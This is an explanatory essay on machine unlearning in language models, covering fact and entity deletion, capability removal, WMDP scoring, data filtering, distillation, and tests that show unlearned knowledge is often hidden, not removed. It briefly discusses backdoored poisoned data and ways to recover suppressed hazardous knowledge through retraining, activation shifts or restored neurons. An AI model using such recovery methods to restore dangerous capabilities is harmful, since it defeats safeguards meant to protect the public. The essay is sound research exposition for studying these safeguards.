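A change can leave many possible worlds open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else? Denying a true statement often has this effect. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the model would have little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible homes. A developer who trains a model to deny that Wyatt is Camila's child creates the same problem. Perhaps Xavier had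 Wyatt with somebody else, or Xavier isn't Wyatt's father. Contraction avoids this because the model only stops asserting that Wyatt is Camila's child.

The model still has to assign some probability to related claims, such as that Camila has any children at all. Hase and colleagues doubt that people can supply the right probabilities. For example, few people know how likely a newly discovered animal is to be venomous if it has a backbone. Experts may reasonably disagree, and averaging the estimates of two opposed camps can produce a figure that nobody believes. The right probability also depends on the model's other beliefs, which editing tests had not taken into account.

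They got around the problem by building a small test world in which the correct probabilities are known. They generated sentences from Wikidata entries and made some facts depend on others, so that, for example, a person who studied at a school of architecture was likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences, edited single facts, and compared the model's probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same evidence. The edits carried over poorly to other facts that should have changed as a result.

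A similar unlearning test could remove where someone studied and check whether the model's guess about their job returns to what is typical. This would cover weak clues as well as strict implications, but only in a world where the researchers have set how strongly each fact supports another.

Editing and unlearning also work in different directions, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. An editor changes a fact and works forwards to its consequences, while someone removing a fact has to work backwards to the facts that support it. Camila's developer needs to do both, because the marriage supports the target and "Camila has a child" follows from the target.

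### Forgetting a whole person

One apparent solution is to remove everything about Camila. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a person, event or other thing together with every fact that directly involves it. Under this definition, a model that has forgotten Harry Potter must not answer "Hogwarts" when asked where he studied, or "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort.

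Of the five facts about Camila's family, t, a and d mention her. They happen to form the smaller of the two minimal deletion sets, so this definition would solve her problem in that small example. In a real model, it would also remove the facts about her job, her birthplace and her restaurant reviews. It covers only facts directly attached to her, so it would not protect her if the model could still connect "the woman who reviews restaurants on Mill Lane" with Wyatt.

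Yamashita and colleagues had the model list facts about a target person and write descriptions of that person, then trained it not to produce either. They did this for 30 real people, one at a time, and tested only with questions that the original model had answered correctly. Mistral 7B lost everything they tested about the target. It could still supply 84.0% of the facts about other people, but could name them from only 69.8% of their descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 70.3% and 49.3%.

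Ordinary gradient ascent was far worse, leaving Mistral with 12.4% of the facts and 9.3% of the names. A fuller list of what to remove also reduced the damage. When the researchers prompted Llama with specific relations, such as place of birth, it listed 87% of the relevant facts instead of 43%, and its scores for other people rose to 85.7% and 66.9%. A precise forget set seems to let training stop sooner, before it damages much other knowledge.

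Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, tried editing the weights directly. Earlier editing methods calculate a separate change for each fact about a person, and these changes can pull in different directions. Their method, CAE, pushes them towards a common direction in which the model answers that it doesn't know. They tested it on 100 famous people from RWKU, again one at a time. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, where "neighbours" are closely related facts that the model should keep:

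| Method | Score on the target (lower is better) | Score on neighbours (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| MEMIT (editing) | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| CAE (editing) | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 |

Each method in the table that forgets more also does more damage to neighbouring knowledge. CAE has the best trade-off of these, since it forgets much more than NPO with nearly the same damage, but it still lowers the neighbours' score by 18.5 points. More damage doesn't always mean more forgetting. Another method, DPO, forgot no more than gradient ascent and left the neighbours' score at 55.2. Han and colleagues also found that CAE was weaker when a question did not name the person, which is how a careful user would ask.

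### Where the boundary comes from

All these figures for damage depend on which facts the researchers decided to protect, and different researchers protected different facts.

Shah and colleagues used the original model to predict which facts would disappear along with the target, and counted the rest as worth keeping. When the target is Stephen King, for example, the name of the protagonist of *The Shining* should survive. On average, the unlearned models answered 61.7% of questions about facts one step from the target, 67.7% about facts two steps away, and 76.5% about common relations among other people, such as who is married to whom. The original model had scored at least 98% on all three.

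Training on a retain set at the same time helped a great deal. With gradient ascent, it raised the average of those three scores from 53.1% to 73.5%, while leakage rose only from 24.8% to 26.7%. But a retain set protects only what is in it and perhaps some similar material.

*GONE* (2026), another benchmark with two- and three-step questions, criticises RWKU for lacking a clear boundary. Its retain set consists of facts whose relation differs from that of the target fact. If the target is who someone's child is, the retain set might cover birthplaces and jobs. This makes the boundary clear but leaves out the facts most at risk. In the invented families, unlearning damaged the other family ties much more than the biographies, and a retain set without family ties would have missed most of that damage.

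The accuracy score for those families has a different limitation. It excludes the minimal deletion set, so it doesn't penalize a method for deliberately deleting Camila's marriage. That is fair when testing whether the method did what the logic required, but the model would no longer know who Xavier's wife is, and the developer should report that loss.

### Cutting the supporting paths

No method yet removes a fact and all the facts that support it while reliably leaving other knowledge intact. The closest attempt among these studies is DUMIC, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. It selects the facts to remove, then uses an ordinary unlearning method to remove them.

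First, it searches for paths from one end of the target to the other. For Camila, it would query the model about her, find Xavier, then query it about Xavier and find Wyatt. It also looks inside the model for names that appear in the middle layers but not in the answer. This raised the share of targets with at least one valid path from 76% to 93% on one model and from 91% to 96% on the other. A second language model then checks whether each path supports the target, since a path could connect Camila and Wyatt without supporting it, for example through a dentist.

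Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to cut. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path, which is known as a minimum cut. Suppose the model gives the marriage a confidence of 0.9, "Wyatt's father is Xavier" 0.5, and "Xavier's child is Wyatt" 0.3. The marriage has a weight of 0.9 and the other two facts have a combined weight of 0.8, so DUMIC removes the other two. A computer can find a minimum cut quickly, even in a large network, which is not true of smallest hitting sets in general. However, the method requires every derivation to form a chain between the two people. The weights also don't reflect whom Camila wants to keep the fact from.

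Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, chosen because they had the most supporting paths. They compared removing the target alone, the target with every supporting fact they had found, and the target with the minimum cut. The table gives their results for NPO with a retain set. The first figure in each cell is how much the supporting paths weakened, where 1 means every path broke. The second is the share of nearby facts outside the supporting network on which the model's answer stayed the same.

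| What the developer removes | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.387 / 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.999 / 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

On Qwen, removing the minimum cut achieves most of the forgetting with little of the damage. On Gemma, it is modestly better than removing the target alone. Removing every supporting fact severely damages Gemma, and with plain gradient ascent, scores on both the nearby facts and a test of general reasoning fall to zero.

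Even an average of 0.883 could leave every target recoverable, because one intact path is enough to recover a target. The researchers' reference network for Qwen contained 3,197 supporting paths, or about 32 for each target. If the missing 0.117 consisted of unbroken paths spread evenly across the targets, each target would still have three or four. A count of targets with no surviving path would be more useful to Camila than the average.

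The results also depend on how many targets the model is told to forget. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues think part of the decline occurred because the search may have missed more paths for the added targets. A company that receives deletion requests every week would pass 200 targets fairly soon.

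## When the target is an ability

A developer who removes every fact about Camila's family still has a model that can work out family trees. That skill is a capability, meaning that the model can do a kind of task on new cases, and no list of facts is equivalent to it. A model could in theory memorise the answers to all 810,000 multiplications of one three-digit number by another, but a model that can multiply also gets four-digit numbers right. If a developer deleted 10,000 of the three-digit answers, the model that can multiply could work them out again.

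A request to remove a skill has to specify which tasks the skill covers, since "medicine" might or might not include anatomy and the biology of viruses. It also has to set a level of performance, because a model that gets 30% of multiplications right has neither clearly lost the skill nor clearly kept it. Finally, it has to specify how much help the model may have. A model might fail a medical question from memory, do better when given four possible answers, and pass easily with the right textbook page in its prompt.

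### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. A boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the right moves doesn't know how to play. Ryle also argued that skill cannot consist in consulting truths before acting, because choosing which truth to consult also takes skill, which would require consulting another truth, and so on without end. For Ryle, knowing how is a disposition to perform well in an open-ended range of situations.

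Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They pointed out that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", and the second plainly means that she knows the answer to a question. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must also know this in a practical form. If she watches a cyclist and somebody tells her "that is a way for you to ride", she may learn the same truth and still be unable to ride. They answered Ryle's regress by arguing that people can act on what they know without consulting it first.

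On Ryle's view, a developer who deletes every textbook explanation of long multiplication may leave the skill untouched, and only testing the model on new problems can show whether the skill is gone. Stanley and Williamson hold that there is a piece of knowledge to remove, but it need not match any sentence in the training data, so the developer would also need to test the model on new problems.

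The two views differ on blocked abilities. Stanley and Williamson describe a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident. They hold that she still knows how to play, though she no longer can. A model trained to refuse medical questions is in a similar position. If knowing how is just the present ability to perform, the refusals are enough to count as forgetting. If the pianist still knows how, the developer needs evidence about what the model could do without the refusals.

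### Removing an old fact from a skill

Programming provides a harmless example of a model that should forget a fact but keep a skill. Programmers rely on libraries of ready-made functions, and the maintainers of these libraries mark some functions as deprecated, which means that programmers should stop using them. In the PyTorch library, for example, `torch.linalg.norm` has replaced `torch.norm`. A model that learned from old code may keep suggesting the old function.

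*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* reports five completions from a model given code that needed a check on whether an object was close to its goal. One used `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three checked the distance in other ways. Overwriting the old function with the new one would push the model towards a single solution. Unlearning only has to make the old function less likely, so the model can keep its other solutions, which are part of its skill.

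One study tested eight unlearning methods on three small programming models, using more than 7,000 cases in which a model had suggested a deprecated function. Gradient ascent strongly suppressed the old functions but also disrupted other code. Negative preference optimization did less damage but also suppressed them less. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set, best balanced suppression against damage. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove, perhaps because the model had seen little code that used alternatives.

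A deprecated function has a name, so a program can search for it in the output. Most abilities have no such marker.

### A skill learned from someone else's data

Yoon and colleagues describe a case in which unlearning should remove a skill as well as the training examples. A company trains its model on mathematical solutions that a rival's model wrote, although the rival forbids this. The company's model gets better at mathematics generally, and the rival demands that the company unlearn the solutions. Yoon and colleagues call such an improvement a derived capability, a competence that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it.

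Suppose the model solved 40% of a set of new problems before this training and 60% afterwards. The company responds by training it to refuse every question in the rival's dataset. The model no longer reproduces any of the solutions, but it still solves 60% of the new problems, so the company keeps the benefit of the rival's work.

Under the retraining standard, the unlearned model should solve about as many of the new problems as a retrained model would. If a retrained model would solve 42%, an unlearned model that solves 60% has kept too much, and one that solves 10% has lost skill that it gained from permitted data. If the retrained model would reach 60% anyway, the company's model may keep all of its skill.

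Checking this requires held-out tasks, which draw on the same skill without reusing the questions in the forget set. For the rival's data, Yoon and colleagues suggest mathematical problems of a different kind from the ones in the dataset. Researchers use similar tasks to check whether unlearning has damaged a model, but here a high score can mean that the model has kept the skill it was supposed to forget. Researchers who counted mathematics as general usefulness would credit the company for preserving the 60%. The score is informative only when compared with that of a retrained model or a substitute for one.

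Overlapping sources can protect a skill from removal, just as they can protect a fact that appears on several pages. If the company used solutions from two rivals, and either set alone would have raised the score to 60%, the company has to remove the skill only once both rivals have complained.

The same reasoning applies to poisoned data, which an attacker plants to make a model behave badly, for instance whenever a secret phrase appears. Nobody wants to keep what the model learned from this data, and a tester who knows the phrase can measure the behaviour directly. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which unlearning the poisoned examples often failed to remove the behaviour.

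### What a WMDP score measures

Developers who want to remove a dangerous ability can't simply ask a model to demonstrate it, so they often use WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark from Li and colleagues. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used WMDP accuracy to measure how well a model had forgotten hazardous knowledge. Using that score to measure danger assumes that a model that picks the right answers knows the facts, and that knowing them enables it to help someone do harm.

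The first assumption is doubtful. With four options, random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When they showed three models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the total. On the other 868, a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained scored 43.2%, compared with 52.8% on the full set.

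If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

A score of 52.8% implies that the model knows 37% of the answers, and 43.2% implies 24%. Even the lower figure may be too high if the remaining questions contain subtler clues. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology texts, their scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the texts familiarised the models with biological language and so helped them pick out likely answers.

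Ryle's chess example calls the second assumption into question. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark tests factual knowledge, while real misuse may also require abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

A low score is more informative if a task depends on these facts and the model can't get them elsewhere. But a model may also score 25% because it isn't used to the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them did not change. A low score right after unlearning can also mean that the developer has suppressed the knowledge without removing it (*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, 2026). A score far below 25% would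 be suspicious too, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to stop a model from learning the hazardous material in the first place. They listed 6,178 technical terms. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. A milder filter passed those documents to a second program, which let some through. Every version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

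They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strict filter lowered the score on the 868 harder questions from 43.2% to 34.7%, so by the formula above, the share of answers the model knew fell from 24% to 13%. In another test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. There the filter lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. Whether this model has lost the knowledge depends on whether the definition allows help such as seeing the options. The filter hardly changed the average score on four tests of general ability.

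The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much computation for an attacker. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

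Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. Some researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge. Some abilities may be too closely tied to useful ones for any filter to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives attacking and defending computer systems as an example, and treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

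Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, partly because GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up basic French from stray phrases in English texts. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little of its knowledge of biology.

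Rathi and Radford admit that their filter looks for medical knowledge, although they want to remove whatever makes a model good at medicine. Some text may build that ability without mentioning anything medical, and the filter would miss it.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. The table compares four approaches for models with about a billion weights. The middle columns show, on a logarithmic scale, how much less likely the right answers became than in an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

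| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to medical answers, yet it was almost as easy to undo as document filtering alone. Poor performance is therefore a bad guide to how much work it would take to restore an ability. Undoing suppression during training took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering, but that was still only two million tokens, or perhaps a few hundred research articles. With more medical training, suppression also lost its advantage over token filtering on the exam questions.

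### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering doesn't help a developer whose model has already learned the skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model becomes safe if it behaves exactly like one that never learned the skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

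The copy was only superficial. When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for another 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same with multiplication and division. So if researchers apply the retraining standard to behaviour alone, a model can pass and, like the pianist, still have the skill.

A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and companies already use it to make cheaper versions of their models. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it has little chance to pick up a skill that unlearning has kept out of them.

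A developer can therefore unlearn a skill first and then distil the result into a new model. Lee and colleagues found that distillation made unlearning harder to reverse for all three methods they tried, but it worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the old model with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for the best method.

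Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. Their method, UNDO, computes

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

Setting α to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 means starting again from random weights. A larger α makes the skill harder to recover, but repairing the model then takes more computation. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

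These were tiny models, and Korean is unusually easy to separate from English. On Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic model, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

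### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

If a capable model loses the ability to multiply but can still add, it can multiply again as soon as a user explains that multiplication is repeated addition. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* and argue that it limits even a perfect removal method.

In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer wants to stop it from reasoning about tigers. The best any method can do is match a model that never trained on anything about tigers, but such a model still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean. A user can type the definition, perhaps under another name, and the model can then reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "big" and "striped" too, but then the model could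 no longer reason about zebras either.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer also has to filter what users ask and what the model answers. They expect filters to be imperfect. A user can split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless one at a time, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

Their paper contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put each abstract in the prompt with its question. The filtered models did well, though they had never trained on the material. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no defence they tried held up against an attacker who also trained the model further. Users don't always have to find the material themselves, since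 a model may acquire a missing capability through an online search tool (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

How much this matters depends on what the user has to supply. Anyone who tells a model that Wyatt is Camila's child already knows her secret, and Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy out of their argument. The abstracts in the biology test contained the answers, so a user who could read them gained little from the model. The more worrying case is a user who supplies a short definition and gets back a long piece of work they could not have done themselves. Removing an ability protects best against people who can't find or explain the missing knowledge, and does little to stop someone with the right textbook.

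Removing background knowledge can also make misuse easier to spot. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the relevant background would have to reason at length about a forbidden task, which would give a monitoring program more text to examine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its own model could restore the ability for trusted users by giving them access to a database of the missing material. Once a company has published the weights, it can't monitor the prompts or decide who gets the database.

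## Telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

A model that no longer names Camila's child may have lost the fact, or may still have it but be unable to state it. Philosophers face a similar problem with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass seems to be fragile if it would break when struck. If knowing a fact is a disposition to answer correctly, then a model seems to know who Camila's child is if it would say "Wyatt" when asked.

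Two well-known counterexamples show what is wrong with this. Mark Johnston described a glass with stiff packing inside it. The glass is as fragile as ever, but it doesn't break when struck because the packing masks its fragility. C. B. Martin described a dead wire connected to a device that makes the wire live the moment anything touches it. Everyone who tests the wire gets a shock, although it was dead until they touched it.

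An unlearned model may fail every question even though it still has the knowledge, because something masks the answer. A tester can train the model further to see whether the answer comes back, but that training may itself teach the model the answer. Yet methods that change a model's weights generally assume that its answers to one set of test questions show what knowledge remains, as *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out.

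A filter resembles the packing because it is separate from the model. When a method changes the weights, the mask is part of the model itself, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions. Randolph Clarke argues that it can, but Sungho Choi argues that it can't, which would mean that a model doesn't know an answer that its own weights reliably block. A developer who keeps the weights private could accept Choi's view. Once the weights are public, anybody can change them, so it matters how small a change would bring the answer back.

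### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without relying on dispositions. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. A method has removed this date from a model if the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true date been 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

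I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is strict enough that a model also fails if it gives 1948 a suspiciously low probability, because anyone who noticed this could work out the answer.

Nobody can directly check whether unlearning removed knowledge from a large model or only hid it, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids the problem of Martin's wire. They collected facts that do not help anyone infer one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and unlearned all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If the unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, retraining on some can make the others accessible again. The retraining data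 does not contain the tested answers, so if the model gets far more of them right than guessing would explain, it must have kept them.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

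For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Complete removal would not have brought the rate down to zero, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, complete removal would give a rate of about 36%, which is still far below 88%. Unlearning more aggressively did not help much. On the historical dates, the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

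The results were different for made-up birthdays, which the researchers first taught the model. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly all of that knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts before removing them, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned from the web.

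A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some facts would not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case. They taught a model birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, so the test works in at least one hard case.

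This test doesn't work for abilities. Facts can be independent of each other, but practising some programming tasks makes a model better at others, so improvement on tasks it hasn't practised could be new learning rather than the return of a hidden ability.

The 88% figure describes the methods of 2024, and later results vary more. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, changed the models' internal activity instead of retraining them. Accuracy rose for some unlearning methods, but the follow-up found no confirmed recovery for two others. One was gradient difference, the method for which Deeb and Roger had recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The two studies used different models and material, but the contrast shows that it is risky to infer removal from a single failed attempt at recovery.

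### Networks small enough to read

In a very small network, researchers can look at the stored knowledge directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks. Each network receives a row of switches and has to answer "yes" if all the switches in any one of several groups are on. Each group, such as switches 6, 10, 11 and 15, stands in for a fact. After training, researchers can find the groups in the first layer, because certain neurons have large weights for exactly the switches in a group.

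The researchers made networks forget one group completely while still recognising the others. They then retrained the networks, either on the forgotten group or only on the other groups. They counted the rounds, up to a limit of 60, until a network again recognised 80% of examples of the forgotten group. In the table, a distance of 0 means the pattern of weights for the forgotten group is the same as before, and 1 means the two patterns are unrelated.

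| Method | Distance from the old pattern | Retraining on the forgotten group | Retraining on other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 rounds | 37 rounds, but 54% of networks never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 rounds | 14 rounds, but 17% never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 rounds | none recovered |

After gradient ascent, networks that failed every test on the forgotten group still had almost exactly their old pattern of weights. More surprisingly, nearly half of these networks (last column) recognised the group again after training on unrelated examples, which can't have taught it to them. This retraining moved the weights almost exactly back along the line on which unlearning had moved them, which rules out the random disturbance that Kodama and colleagues considered as an explanation.

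Distillation trained a new network to copy the old one on permitted examples only. None of the distilled networks recovered the forgotten group within 60 rounds, even when the retraining data covered every group. This fits the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, in which a distilled model also had to learn the missing skill almost from scratch. The failure to recover is better evidence of removal than the distance of 1.013, because any new network would probably arrange its neurons differently, even one that knew the group.

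These networks show that a model can score perfectly on a forgetting test even when its weights have hardly changed. But we can't tell from them how often this happens in language models, which have billions of weights and far messier knowledge.

### Neurons that push an answer down

Nobody can read a large model's weights in this way, but researchers can estimate which neurons raise the probability of an answer and which lower it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, calculated each neuron's influence as

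influence = the neuron's activation × how fast the answer's probability changes as that activation rises

Suppose one neuron contributes +0.3 to the answer "Wyatt". Unlearning could erase the knowledge by reducing this contribution to zero, or hide it by leaving the +0.3 in place and adding a contribution of −0.3 elsewhere. The model would stop outputting "Wyatt" in both cases, but in the second, anything that disrupted the −0.3 contribution would bring the answer back.

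Yang and colleagues unlearned facts about celebrities from two models with about 3 billion weights each. The common methods increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. The researchers call the neurons that suppress the knowledge "spurious unlearning neurons". They propose a method, SSIUU, that penalises any growth in negative influence during unlearning.

They then retrained the models, either on 10% of the forget set or on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to it. The table shows accuracy on the remaining forgotten questions, all of which the models had got wrong just before retraining.

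| Method | Llama, 10% of forget set | Llama, unrelated data | Qwen, 10% of forget set | Qwen, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

Each question had three options, so a model that had lost the facts and was guessing would score about 33%. Most of the scores for unrelated data are below that, so they don't prove that knowledge came back. Gradient ascent on Qwen is the clear exception, at 64%. The attacks with part of the forget set give stronger evidence, with gradient ascent scoring well above chance on both models.

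SSIUU did best in every column, though on Llama it was only slightly better than NPO. Its developers also found that it reduced positive influence and kept negative influence from growing. That finding is not convincing on its own, because the method trains the model to do well on this measurement. The retraining results count for more because they are independent of the measurement.

### Right answers behind low scores

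In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other people had unlearned and made public. The models were supposed to have forgotten the cybersecurity material in WMDP. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures. The researchers scored the 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual format, a model picks A, B, C or D, and some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the second format, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that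 the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

A model that had lost the material would also rank some right answers first. Many WMDP questions contain clues that help a model guess, and choosing only questions that the original model got right favours the guessable ones. The ideal baseline would be the score of a model that never trained on the material, tested on the same questions. Without that score, we can't tell how much each of the 14 models still knows. But these models did much better in one format than in the other, which is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone.

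The study also looked inside the models and, according to 凤凰网, found two main kinds of hiding. In the first, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption in the model's calculations. The methods that look best on the usual test work this way. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had already raised the same suspicion about RMU in 2024, describing it as flooding a model's internal numbers with "junk" whenever the text was hazardous. Clearing the junk brought back a good part of the knowledge but not all of it, so RMU may also have done some deeper damage.

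In the second kind, the model seems to compute the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it near the end. Gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods produced this result. They left behind a group of neurons that are active on all text and increased their activity, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

The researchers found that two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's internal activity in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. When they cancelled this shift, the share of right answers that ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Because the starting figures are all below half, these models would have passed the ranking test on its own if the figures refer to the same questions as the count of 14. In that case, more than 14 models merely hide the knowledge.

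In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier settings also made some right answers rank first again. These neurons were more plausibly blocking the answers than storing them. The restored settings come from the original model, so they could have put the knowledge itself back. But in related experiments, most single facts took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove, so a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many different questions.

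An outside auditor can rarely repeat these experiments. Ranking the answers requires access to the model's probabilities, and restoring neurons requires the weights of both the original and the unlearned model. The developer has all of these and could publish the results.

### One question, many answers

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it the same question again. Most researchers test unlearned models with greedy decoding, which shows only a model's first choice. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" 97% of the time and "Wyatt" 3% of the time. A greedy test will never show the name. Someone who asks 50 times, with the randomness that chatbots normally use, has a good chance of seeing it:

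1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78

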